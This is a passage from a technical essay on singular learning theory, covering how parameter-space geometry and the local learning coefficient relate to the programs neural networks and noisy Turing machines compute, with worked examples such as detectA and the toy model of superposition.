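This comes close to what Furman asked for. The labels are whole numbers, the boundaries are exact, and the labels distinguish between networks that compute the same function. But the number of independent values that travel from input to output is the same in every stratum, because it equals the rank of the map. The strata differ only in channels that begin or end inside the network, which don't affect its output. Linear networks also can't represent subroutines like comparison, which requires a nonlinearity.

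### Measuring how degenerate a point is

Functional dimension measures only first-order effects, so it doesn't distinguish a direction in which the output changes in proportion to the square of the step from one in which the output doesn't change at all. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed with his students and collaborators, has a finer measure. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces the theory.

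Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly and the point is more degenerate.

| Excess loss near w* | Volume V(ε) | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 10,000-fold |
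|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 10-fold |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 10,000-fold |

An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in n dimensions has λ = n/2, and a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. So 2λ acts as an effective parameter count, though it need not be a whole number.

A single tanh unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), shows how λ changes when a part goes unused. If the correct function is tanh(x), both parameters have to be right, the loss around the minimum at a = b = 1 is quadratic in every direction, and λ = 1. If the correct function is zero, it is enough for either a or b to be zero. The excess loss near the origin is then proportional to a²b² and λ = 1/2, so the unused unit still adds to λ, but half as much as one that the task needs.

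In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman describes the coefficient as a kind of robustness to perturbation. If many nearby parameter settings perform almost equally well, the solution doesn't depend on exact values.

### How near is near enough?

The reducible settings of a tanh network have zero volume, so a randomly chosen setting almost surely isn't one of them. The network with v = 0.000001 is still off the stratum. To say that a trained network runs a smaller program, we have to choose an arbitrary threshold for how close to the stratum is close enough, and strata were supposed to remove the need for one.

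Farrugia-Roberts makes this dependence explicit by defining the proximate rank, the lowest rank a network can reach when each weight changes by at most a chosen radius. Suppose a network has three tanh units with incoming weights 1, 2 and 3, zero biases, and outgoing weights 1, 0.05 and 0.001. Its proximate rank is 3 at a radius of 0.0001, 2 at 0.01 and 1 at 0.1.

Calculating the proximate rank can be hard even with a fixed radius. Each unit's incoming weight and bias mark a point in the plane, and a group of units can merge if their points fit inside one small square. Finding the most compressible neighbour therefore involves covering the points with as few such squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether a network has a neighbour of a given rank or less is NP-complete, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP. He warns against overstating this result,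 because the proof relies on specially constructed networks. Networks that arise in practice may be easy, and a simple greedy method gives an upper bound on the proximate rank.

One reply to the objection about zero volume is that training isn't a random draw, so it could favour settings that a random draw would never hit. Farrugia-Roberts points to a 2021 study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or highly correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove or merge them without much loss of performance. This supports the view that training moves towards strata, but not that it lands on them exactly. The objection is weaker for ReLU networks, because the settings that produce dead units fill open regions of parameter space.

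Furman's replies to commenters suggest another answer. The gradient is zero in a degenerate direction and close to zero near a degenerate point, so gradient descent has difficulty escaping. Strata can therefore influence training at nearby points without a cutoff for which points count as near. This answer seems right about training, but it replaces a program label with degrees of influence. Almost every point in a smooth network would be influenced by several strata and belong to none of the reducible ones.

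### Degeneracy without a missing part

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that degenerate parameters make a network's algorithm harder to work out, because they take no part in the computation and may obscure its structure. Some degeneracy has little to do with which subroutines are present.

One source of apparent degeneracy is a shortage of data. In *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) study which parameter settings give the same outputs on a finite list of inputs. Near almost every setting of a ReLU network, the parameter space separates smoothly into directions that change those outputs and directions that don't. There can't be more independent directions that change the outputs than there are outputs on the list. A network with a million parameters, one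 output and a hundred training examples has at least 999,900 independent directions that leave its training outputs unchanged to first order. Most of these might change its outputs on other inputs. The definition of degeneracy given earlier avoids this problem because it requires the function to stay the same on every input, but researchers can measure a network only on the inputs they have.

A direction in parameter space can be redundant on all inputs even when no unit is redundant. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of ReLU networks from which no unit can be removed, but whose parameters can still move continuously, in ways other than ordinary rescaling, without changing the function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, by Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, shows that this freedom can arise from the way layers combine. In some of the paper's networks, each pair of consecutive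 layers has no hidden redundancy on its own, but the whole network does, so the redundancy can't be assigned to any one part.

An additional part can even come with more degeneracy. According to *Simple versus Short*, the complexity measure in singular learning theory favors more than short descriptions, and in one setting it also favors programs that correct errors as they run. Error correction is extra machinery, but it can make a program more tolerant of changes to its parameters.

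A function can also have a large fibre because many different programs compute it. *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions* counts a layered network's settings for a function by adding up all the ways to compose that function from one step per layer. Suppose each of two layers can apply any of the four functions from one bit to one bit: return 0, return 1, copy or flip. Of the 16 combinations, 6 always return 0, but only 2 return the input unchanged (copy twice or flip twice). The larger fibre of the constant function combines several methods, so its size doesn't measure the simplicity of any one of them.

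One reply is to discount the kinds of degeneracy that every parameter setting has. For example, comparing the functional dimension with the architecture's maximum removes the effect of rescaling. But this doesn't help with Grillo and Montúfar's networks or with error correction, which have to be recognised case by case.

### Different programs with the same degeneracy

The six-weight network returns the larger input by computing x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). With other weights it returns the smaller input by computing x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). Both settings have functional dimension 4, so the number of degenerate directions doesn't distinguish between them.

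Strata could still be used to identify programs if each separate piece of a stratum counted as its own program. This distinguishes the program that returns the larger input from the one that returns the smaller. Returning the larger input requires two positive output weights, while returning the smaller requires one positive and one negative. Any path between the two programs therefore takes some output weight through zero, where the functional dimension drops to 3 or less.

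Pieces of the stratum don't separate two ways of finding the larger input. The network can also compute x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which starts from the second input and adds the difference when the first is larger. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe the general form of this change, in which the boundary where a unit switches on stays in place, the unit becomes active on the opposite side, and units that are always on make up the difference. Every path between the two versions changes the function, but a path can connect them while the functional dimension stays at 4. Both methods therefore get the same label, whether or not they should count as different programs.

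Missing connections are a more serious difficulty. Under the rough definition of a program as a list of parts and their inputs, it matters that the first hidden unit receives x₁ but not x₂, so that its weight on x₂ is exactly zero. But changing that weight to 0.1 changes the function, so the zero doesn't create a degenerate direction, and the functional dimension is 4 with or without the connection.

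## Turing machines placed in a smooth space

Nobody knows in advance which program a neural network runs, so nobody can check a proposed program label against the right answer. A Turing machine's program, by contrast, is written out in full, so mathematicians can start from known programs, build a smooth space around them, and see whether the geometry near each program reflects its parts.

### A program as a table

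A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a current state from a finite list. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row specifies the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, used a task called detectA, in which the machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, analyse this machine for the task:

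| Symbol read | Current state | Writes | Next state | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank | reject | stays |
| blank | accept | blank | accept | stays |
| A | reject | A | accept | stays |
| A | accept | A | accept | stays |
| B | reject | B | reject | moves right |
| B | accept | B | accept | stays |

The machine starts in the reject state on the first letter. It moves right past any Bs, switches to accept at the first A, and stays there.

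A universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program. It receives the program as a table, called the code, on one of its tapes and looks up the matching row at each step. Codes are discrete, since an entry for the next state is either "accept" or "reject".

### Codes with reading errors

Clift and colleagues make the codes continuous by replacing each entry in the last three columns with a probability distribution. For example, "accept" could become "accept with probability 0.99, reject with probability 0.01". Whenever the universal machine uses an entry, it draws a fresh sample from that distribution. The probability of each final state is then a polynomial in the probabilities in the code, so it varies smoothly with them.

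Each row of the detectA table needs five numbers: two for the symbol, one for the next state and two for the head. The six rows therefore give a 30-dimensional space. Ordinary programs are corners of this space, where every entry is certain, and all other points are noisy codes.

Suppose only one entry is noisy. When the machine reads A in the reject state, it should switch to accept, but with probability w it stays in reject. If we run the machine for two steps on the input BA, it passes the B in the first step and reads the A in the second, so it gives the wrong answer with probability w. On AB, it reads the A in the first step. If it stays in reject, the head is still on the A and the machine can switch to accept in the second step, so the answer is wrong only with probability w².

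Murfet and Troiani measure a noisy code's error by H, the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the inputs. If the six inputs A, B, AA, AB, BA and BB are equally likely, H in this example is (w² + 3w⁴)/6, where the w² comes from BA and the 3w⁴ from the three strings that start with A. If every prediction includes a tiny fixed chance of error, the usual loss for probabilistic predictions stays within constant factors of H near a correct program. The two functions therefore have the same flat directions to second order and the same local learning coefficient, the number from singular learning theory that is lower at more degenerate points.

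### Counting the errors that matter

An error syndrome lists which readings of the code went wrong during a run. In a two-step run of detectA, the universal machine reads each next-state entry in eight places. It compares the state after the first step with all six rows, drawing a new sample for each comparison. It can also use the entry directly in the second step, or carry the first step's state forward if no row matches. Of the eight syndromes with one error for the noisy entry above, only the one with the error in the direct use makes the machine reject BA.

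The influence function gᵢ(x) counts the syndromes with a single error of type i that produce a wrong answer on input x. The index i specifies both an entry and the wrong value that replaces it, so each of the 30 coordinates has its own influence function.

Let wᵢ be the probability of error i. When all these probabilities are small, the chance of a wrong answer on x is approximately

w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + w₃₀g₃₀(x).

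H is the average of the square of this sum. Multiplying out the square gives a term wᵢwⱼ·E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)] for every pair of errors, where E is the average over inputs. Differentiating twice gives

½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)].

The table of these second derivatives, called the Hessian, describes how H curves in each direction. H and its slope are zero at a correct program, so the Hessian is the first part of the geometry that can differ between correct programs. An entry for two different errors is nonzero when both can cause a wrong answer on the same input.

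A direction is flat to second order when its combination of influence functions is zero on every input. This happens if an error has no influence, or if the effects of several errors are proportional and can cancel. The Hessian has no flat directions only if each possible error affects the outputs in a way the others can't reproduce.

### The thirty directions of detectA

Murfet and Troiani work out all 30 influence functions for the two-step machine. For 24 of them, no single error changes the answer on any of the six inputs. For example, the machine never reaches the row for a blank in the accept state. It also doesn't matter what the machine writes over a B, because the head never reads that square again.

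The other six errors have these counts:

| Current row | Error | A | AA | AB | B | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accept | switches to reject | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blank, reject | switches to accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | switches to accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, reject | fails to accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | head stays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
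| B, reject | head moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last three errors affect only BA, so their influence functions are proportional. If the probability that the head stays on a B rises slightly, lowering the probability of failing to accept an A by twice as much cancels the effect to first order. If the probability of moving left instead of right rises slightly, an equal reduction in the probability of failing to accept cancels the effect to first order. These are the two coordinated flat directions. At the exact program, the probability of failing to accept is already zero, so both directions would make it negative and leave the space of noisy codes.

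That leaves four curved directions out of 30. One of them is a single entry, the instruction to stay in the accept state when the machine reads an A. Every string that starts with A depends on it in the second step.

The other three directions combine the remaining five errors. In the most strongly curved one, the largest contribution comes from accepting on a B, followed by failing to move right. Both errors damage the part of the machine that scans past Bs. In another direction, false acceptance on a B has the opposite sign to the errors that make the machine miss the A in BA. The least curved direction consists mostly of accepting on a blank, which matters only for the input B, where the head runs off the end of the string. Murfet and Troiani warn against reading too much into the curvatures of H, because those of the loss can differ, although both have the same number of curved directions.

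An error that is harmless alone can matter in combination with another. Writing an A over a B is harmless if the head moves right. If the head also fails to move, the machine reads the A it wrote in the second step and accepts. This interaction does not appear in the Hessian, only in higher derivatives.

### Branches and error correction

The top row of the table has no input in common with the other five, so the Hessian entries that link it to them are all zero. Murfet and Troiani describe the general pattern. Suppose a machine first sorts its inputs into two groups and then uses separate rows for each group. An error in the rows for one group can't affect the other group's outputs. For any pair of errors from different branches, at least one influence function is zero on every input, so the average of their product is zero. If we list the errors branch by branch, with the sorting stage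 last, the Hessian has the form

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Branch 1** | H₁ | 0 | A₁₃ |
| **Branch 2** | 0 | H₂ | A₂₃ |
| **Sorting** | A₃₁ | A₃₂ | A₃₃ |

The zeros are evidence of separation, though they don't prove that the program has a branch. Influence functions are never negative, so a zero entry means that no tested input is sensitive to both errors. But the 24 harmless errors in detectA also give zeros, and those errors don't form a branch.

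Error correction affects the higher derivatives. Suppose a program gives the right answer whenever at most C readings go wrong. The probability of a wrong answer then starts with terms of degree C + 1 in the error probabilities, and H, which squares it, starts at degree 2(C + 1). If d error probabilities can vary, all points within a distance r of the program have H at most proportional to r^(2(C+1)). To keep H below ε, it is enough for r to be about ε^(1/(2(C+1))), and the volume within that distance is proportional to r^d. The local learning coefficient λ therefore satisfies

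λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

With no error correction, C = 0 and this is the usual upper bound of d/2. Correcting one error halves the bound.

This result makes precise the claim in *Simple versus Short* that the complexity measure favours programs that correct errors. It requires a restriction on which errors are possible, because if the universal machine misreads the state it writes in the last step, no later step can repair the mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore allow only a chosen set of errors, which confines the noisy codes to one face of the full space.

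For detectA, the 24 harmless errors define such a face. The program corrects any single error among them, so its coefficient on that face is at most 24/4 = 6, instead of 12. It doesn't correct every pair. On the input A, for example, the machine could write a B over the A in the first step and then misread the row for B in the accept state, which would make it reject. The bound of 6 doesn't apply to the full 30-dimensional space. Adding error-correcting rows to a program could also create new places for errors.

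### Corners without walls

This construction has an exact program at each corner, but it doesn't assign every other point in the space to one of those programs. In the example above, detectA turns into a machine that rejects everything as w rises from 0 to 1, but no value in between marks the switch, as on Furman's path.

A path between two corners need not change the outputs. The row for a blank in the accept state is never used, so its head entry can change gradually from "stays" to "moves left" while every answer remains correct. The two ends have different tables, but few people would say the machine's method has changed. Clift and colleagues found a 14-dimensional family of correct noisy codes for detectA, including points that aren't ordinary programs.

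Programs in this setting differ in how the error grows around their corners, but even that may not identify a program uniquely. Clift and colleagues found another detectA machine by random sampling. It moves left after finding an A, so for strings that start with A, the row for a blank must keep it in the accept state, and errors in that row matter instead. Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines in only one direction, the error of failing to accept an A, and find the same curvature. Their general theory allows different programs for the same function to have different geometry, but this comparison is not an example.

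Clift and colleagues also built the space from program tables, so its corners are discrete programs by construction. The results show that geometry can reflect the structure of a known program, but finding an unknown program from geometry alone is harder.

### How much depends on the construction

The geometry depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine one with a built-in lookup table that recognises part of a program and returns its answer without running the steps. The skipped rows would have no influence, so any structure in them would disappear from the Hessian. They think it is probably unreasonable to expect one canonical geometry for each program, because the internal structure lies in how a machine executes the program's table rather than in the table itself. Switching universal machines changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant,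 but nobody has proved a comparable result for the geometry.

How samples are drawn also matters. The detectA table lists one harmful syndrome on BA for switching to accept on a B, even though "accept" is the right answer for BA. The universal machine draws a separate sample for each row it compares with its state, so an error in one comparison can leave it with no matching row, and it then stays in reject.

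A simpler noise model would draw each entry once per step and use that value throughout the step. The count for this error on BA would then fall from 1 to 0, and the count for the head staying on a B would fall from 2 to 1. The other counts would stay the same. In this small example, changing the noise would change the curvatures, but there would still be four curved directions and 26 flat ones.

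Restricting the inputs and the running time also affects which errors count as harmless. Murfet and Troiani assume a finite set of inputs and a fixed number of steps, and they acknowledge the fixed running time as a limitation. Even if the correct program always stops within that time, a run with errors might never stop, so the geometry could keep changing as the time limit increases. Their machine is also not fully universal, because it can simulate only programs with a fixed set of symbols and states, though a large enough set covers any finite collection of programs.

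### Short programs and structural Bayesianism

Clift and colleagues prove that short programs limit how large the learning coefficient can be. Suppose the table allows N symbols and M states, so each row has N + M free parameters (for detectA, 3 + 2 = 5). If some correct program uses only c rows, counted as the number of symbols it uses times the number of states, the entries in all the other rows can vary freely without changing the answers. Only c(N + M) parameters have to be right, so

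λ ≤ ½(N + M)c.

Here λ is the coefficient for the whole task, the lowest value at any correct point. The correct program with the smallest c gives the best bound. Clift and colleagues use this smallest c as a version of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a job. The theorem doesn't show that λ equals program length. The coefficient also depends on how a program uses its rows, so two programs of the same length could have different coefficients.

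Clift and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling noisy codes that fit a set of examples. For detectA, with strings of up to ten letters and ten steps, the estimates ranged from about 3.2 to 8.1, compared with 15 for a model without degeneracy. For a task that checks whether a string has equal numbers of As and Bs, the space has 240 dimensions and the estimates were about 4, compared with 120 for a model without degeneracy. They describe these estimates as rough, and some for detectA had standard deviations above 2. Still, the estimates are far enough below 15 and 120 to support the view that most directions near a solution have little effect.

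Murfet and Troiani conclude more broadly that Bayesian inference over noisy codes can favour one implementation of a function over another, a conclusion they call structural Bayesianism. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over parameters and updates it as data arrive. Two exact programs that give identical answers fit the data equally well. But each is surrounded by noisy codes, and with enough data most of the probability ends up near the program with the lower λ, because more of its neighbours also fit well.

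This conclusion follows from established asymptotic results if the two coefficients differ. Its importance with realistic amounts of data is less certain. Murfet and Troiani expect that smaller terms in the theory, which λ doesn't capture, may be significant for program synthesis. The argument is also about Bayesian inference, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent.

### Program length in neural networks

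Murfet and Troiani present the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. In their space, each coordinate is the probability of a particular reading error, so a derivative has a direct meaning in the machine's execution. Neural network weights are not designed to have this connection, and Murfet and Troiani point out that an arbitrary smooth space containing the same programs would generally lack it.

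In *Proof idea* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq sketched an argument that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to a limited form of Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Shorter programs can get more weight because more codes run them. If all codes have 100 bits and a program needs only 30, the other 70 can take any values, so 2⁷⁰ codes run that program, compared with 2⁶⁰ for a program that needs 40 bits. Bushnaq proposed that simple programs likewise take up more of a network's parameter space.

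Daniel Murfet replied that the connection to program length isn't automatic. If the weights take only finitely many values, the standard error bound holds for any initial probabilities, so program length matters only if someone builds it into those probabilities. If the weights are continuous, λ controls the leading term in the error as data accumulate, and the initial probabilities affect only a term that stays constant. He accepted that λ is linked to program length for Turing machines, where unused code creates degeneracy, but the link would need a separate argument for neural networks.

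Bushnaq's later post, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), proves a more limited result. Take any setting of a network's parameters that predicts the data well. Over n examples, the total error of Bayesian learning, measured in bits, is at most

(that setting's own total error) + nε + log₂(V/V_ε).

V is the volume of all allowed parameters, and V_ε is the volume of those whose predictions match the chosen setting to within ε on every possible input. If one in 2²⁰ settings matches (about one in a million), the last term is 20 bits. This term works like a description length, but for a location in parameter space rather than the steps of a program. Unlike the usual results in singular learning theory, the bound doesn't require the examples to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

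To turn this into a statement about programs, Bushnaq would need to translate between networks and programs in both directions. He conjectures that a universal machine with enough time and memory can imitate learning on any network using a fixed number of extra bits, and thinks something like this is true. The reverse would require every short program to occupy a correspondingly large volume of the network's parameter space. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network includes even families of polynomials. It might hold for networks that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he found this harder to prove than he expected.

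Experiments support a connection between λ and another kind of description length, the number of bits needed to store a network's weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed language models from the Pythia family by methods such as storing the weights with less precision. Estimates of λ were closely related to how compressible the models were. A network whose weights need fewer bits is simpler in one sense, but the number of bits doesn't identify the network's subroutines or show that it runs a short program.

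## Regions defined by probability in a toy model

The local learning coefficient λ describes the loss around a single point. Singular learning theory also uses it to compare regions of parameter space by how much probability each contains. Nearly all of that probability can lie far from the regions' borders, and then the exact position of the borders hardly matters.

### How regions compete

Bayesian inference starts from a distribution called the prior. After n examples, it multiplies the prior density at each setting w by e^(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples. It then rescales the result to add up to 1, which gives the updated distribution, called the posterior.

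A region's weight is the sum of these products over all its settings, before the rescaling. Its free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of that weight, so a region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. A region whose free energy is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Let L be the lowest loss in the region. Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute little, and by the definition of λ the volume of the rest is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ. The weight is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), which gives

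F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

Here c covers the terms that stay constant or grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior.

Suppose region A has the lower λ and region B has the lower loss. With few examples, A can contain more probability. Because n grows faster than log n, B eventually overtakes it. The two regions swap places when

n(L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n + (c_B − c_A).

Researchers call the competing regions phases and the swap a Bayesian phase transition. If two regions have the same loss, as in the argument for structural Bayesianism, there is no such trade-off, and the region with the smaller λ has more probability when n is large. For example, if λ is 7 in one region and 8 in the other and the constants are equal, the first has 1,000 times as much probability as the second at n = 1,000.

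### Why the borders need not be exact

Suppose a region is the interval from −1 to 1 for a single weight w, with loss w² and a flat prior. Moving the upper limit from 1 to 0.5 removes about 1.3% of the region's probability at n = 10 and less than one part in a trillion at n = 100.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions if the border stays away from the best points. Every setting in the strip between the old and new borders has a loss at least δ above the minimum, for some δ > 0. As n grows, the strip's weight shrinks relative to the region's at least as fast as n^λ · e^(−nδ), so moving the border changes neither nL nor λ log n. If the best points form a line and the border cuts it in half, the free energy rises by about log 2, or 0.69, which also doesn't grow with n.

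Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, allow the regions to overlap. They divide the prior between overlapping regions using smooth weights that add up to 1, so a parameter setting in an overlap counts partly towards each region.

This makes a division of parameter space robust, but it doesn't determine which division to use. Someone could cut a single valley into two regions along an arbitrary line and calculate a free energy for each. The comparison is informative only if each region has its own dominant point, around which most of its probability is concentrated.

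### Six features in two dimensions

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The version with six inputs compresses six numbers, called features, into two hidden values and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature i has an arrow Wᵢ in the plane and a bias bᵢ, which makes 18 parameters in total. In every example, only one feature j is on, with a value μ between 0 and 1. Output i is then

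max(0, μ·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bᵢ),

where the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90°, zero at 90° and negative beyond that.

Arrows at least 90° apart don't interfere, but only four arrows fit in the plane that way. A square can therefore store four features perfectly, but it leaves out the other two. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples. Each omitted feature adds 1/18 to it, because the average of μ² is 1/3 and each feature is on in one example out of six, so the square's loss is 2/18, or 0.111.

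A regular pentagon, or 5-gon, stores five features. Neighbouring arrows are only 72° apart, but biases of −0.28 remove most of the interference. The ignored sixth feature accounts for 0.056 of the pentagon's loss of 0.069.

A regular hexagon, or 6-gon, stores all six features, but less accurately. Its arrows have length 1.32 and its biases are −0.62. When a feature has value 1, the model outputs 1.13 for it and 0.25 instead of 0 for each of its two neighbours. The model outputs 0 for a feature with a value below about 0.35.

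Chen and colleagues proved that such polygons are critical points of the loss and calculated λ exactly for some of them. For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the hexagon's 18 directions change it and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, provided the arrow stays short and the bias negative. This rules out three more directions, leaving 14, so λ = 7.

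| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The pentagon is simpler and the hexagon more accurate, so the formula predicts a swap.

### The crossing near n = 600

To calculate where the swap happens, Chen and colleagues also needed the constants. They assumed that the main contribution comes from the prior, a normal distribution that makes long arrows and large biases less likely. It adds half the sum of the squared parameters, which is 3.62417 for the pentagon and 6.37767 for the hexagon. The regions have equal free energy when

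0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.7535.

The solution is n ≈ 601. The free energies around that point are as follows.

| n | F of 5-gon | F of 6-gon | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 6 to 1 for the 5-gon |
| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 | equal |
| 700 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 6 to 1 for the 6-gon |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon |

The probabilities change smoothly with n, but the odds go from 6 to 1 in one direction to 6 to 1 in the other over only about 200 examples.

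The constants matter at this scale. Without them the crossing would be at about 445, and an error of 1 in their difference would move the crossing by about 55. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are not well understood.

The scaling of the loss matters even more. The calculation uses the full squared error as the loss, whereas Chen and colleagues' probability model multiplies it by ½. With that factor, the same equation gives a crossing near 1,320.

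They then checked the prediction by sampling from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through parameter space at random and, if run long enough, visits each region in proportion to its probability. At each n they generated ten datasets and kept 3,000 samples for each. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700, which matches the prediction based on the full squared error, not the one based on half of it.

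The check works only over a limited range of n. Below n = 400, more samples lie far from any known critical point, and the classification becomes unreliable. In a run at n = 4,000, most sampling chains rarely left the region where they started, so the share of samples in each region no longer measured that region's probability.

### Regions drawn by counting corners

Chen and colleagues defined the regions themselves. They classified each sample by its number of positive biases and the number of corners on its convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that encloses the tips of all the arrows. A network with five corners and no positive biases belongs to the pentagon's region, even if its five arrows have unequal lengths.

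For the pentagon, this border is far from the best points. The unused sixth arrow can be up to about 0.53 long without changing the loss, and the sides of the pentagon are 0.95 from its centre. The arrow's tip therefore always falls inside the pentagon and doesn't add a corner.

The rule works less well for squares. The biases of a perfect square are exactly zero, so a tiny change can make one positive and move the network into another region. For this reason, Chen and colleagues stopped counting positive biases when they repeated the experiment with four features. With five features, they adopted a special rule for squares with a positive bias. In some variants of the square, one corner can also shrink towards the centre without changing the loss, which reduces the number of corners from four to three.

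They also checked the classification by grouping similar samples and inspecting some from each group. Above n = 400, the samples lay close to known critical points. This is the main evidence that the regions suit the problem, because the free energy formula would also apply to other regions.

### Jumps during training

In this model, gradient descent stops at many of the places where the posterior concentrates, even though it doesn't sample from the posterior. Chen and colleagues started 400 training runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100 and trained each for 5,000 passes through 1,000 examples. The loss repeatedly levelled off at values that matched their list of critical points, and lower plateaus had higher estimates of λ. The estimates for the most degenerate points were negative, which λ itself can't be, but they were still in the correct order.

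In another set of runs, which started near squares, they followed the arrows from one plateau to the next. They use a minus sign for a corner whose output is dead, so that the network always returns 0 for that feature. A plus sign marks a feature outside the polygon for which the network always returns 1/12, the feature's average value. They observed these sequences:

| Sequence | Features stored |
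|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 → 2 → 3 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 |

Each step adds one feature, except the last, which changes the constant output for the ignored feature from 0 to 1/12. At each step, the loss fell and the estimate of λ rose.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a sudden fall in the loss doesn't show that any one component changed abruptly. In the toy model, though, the arrows show what changed.

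The best-documented transition in the posterior, from the pentagon to the hexagon, did not occur in any of the training runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may be possible but very unlikely at each step. Free energy measures how much probability each region contains, but not how far apart the regions are or how high the loss is between them. A training run can therefore stay at a pentagon even when hexagons have much higher posterior probability.

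### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

A dynamical transition occurs when a training run moves from near one critical point to near another. Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every dynamical transition in neural network training has a matching Bayesian transition. If training jumps from A to B, the posterior should switch from concentrating near A to concentrating near B at some sample size.

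The hypothesis doesn't require every swap in the posterior to have a matching jump in training, so the missing jump from pentagon to hexagon doesn't refute it. A training jump between regions that never swap places in the posterior would refute it.

Jumps in training usually lower the loss, and when they do, the swap equation with equal constants has a relevant solution only if λ rises. For example, Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from 4⁺ to the pentagon at about n = 380. They found a probable antecedent for every observed transition except the two from one stored feature to two. For those two, the posterior would switch at such small n that the result depends on uncertain constants and estimates of λ.

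This is weaker support than a sampled transition would be. For most of the jumps, Chen and colleagues inferred the antecedent from the formula, using some estimated inputs. They directly observed the swap between pentagon and hexagon in the posterior, but that jump never occurred during training.

Later experiments tested some consequences of the hypothesis. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Regret replaces the loss and measures the gap between the network's expected reward and the best possible one. The paper predicted that regret would fall in sudden steps and that λ would rise at each step.

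They trained networks to guide a mouse to cheese in a square grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 runs, the average estimates of λ in these three phases were 28, 126 and 329.

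These results fit the hypothesis, and the mouse's strategies look more like different programs than the polygons do. However, a rise in λ is only one condition for an antecedent. Elliott and colleagues say that exactly how the posterior relates to the results of training is still unknown, and that a different prior could delay or remove a Bayesian transition. In the final phase, λ also declined gradually while the mouse's behaviour stayed almost the same.

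Grokking, another kind of sudden learning, fits the pattern less well. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 53. The estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, while accuracy on the training examples barely changed.

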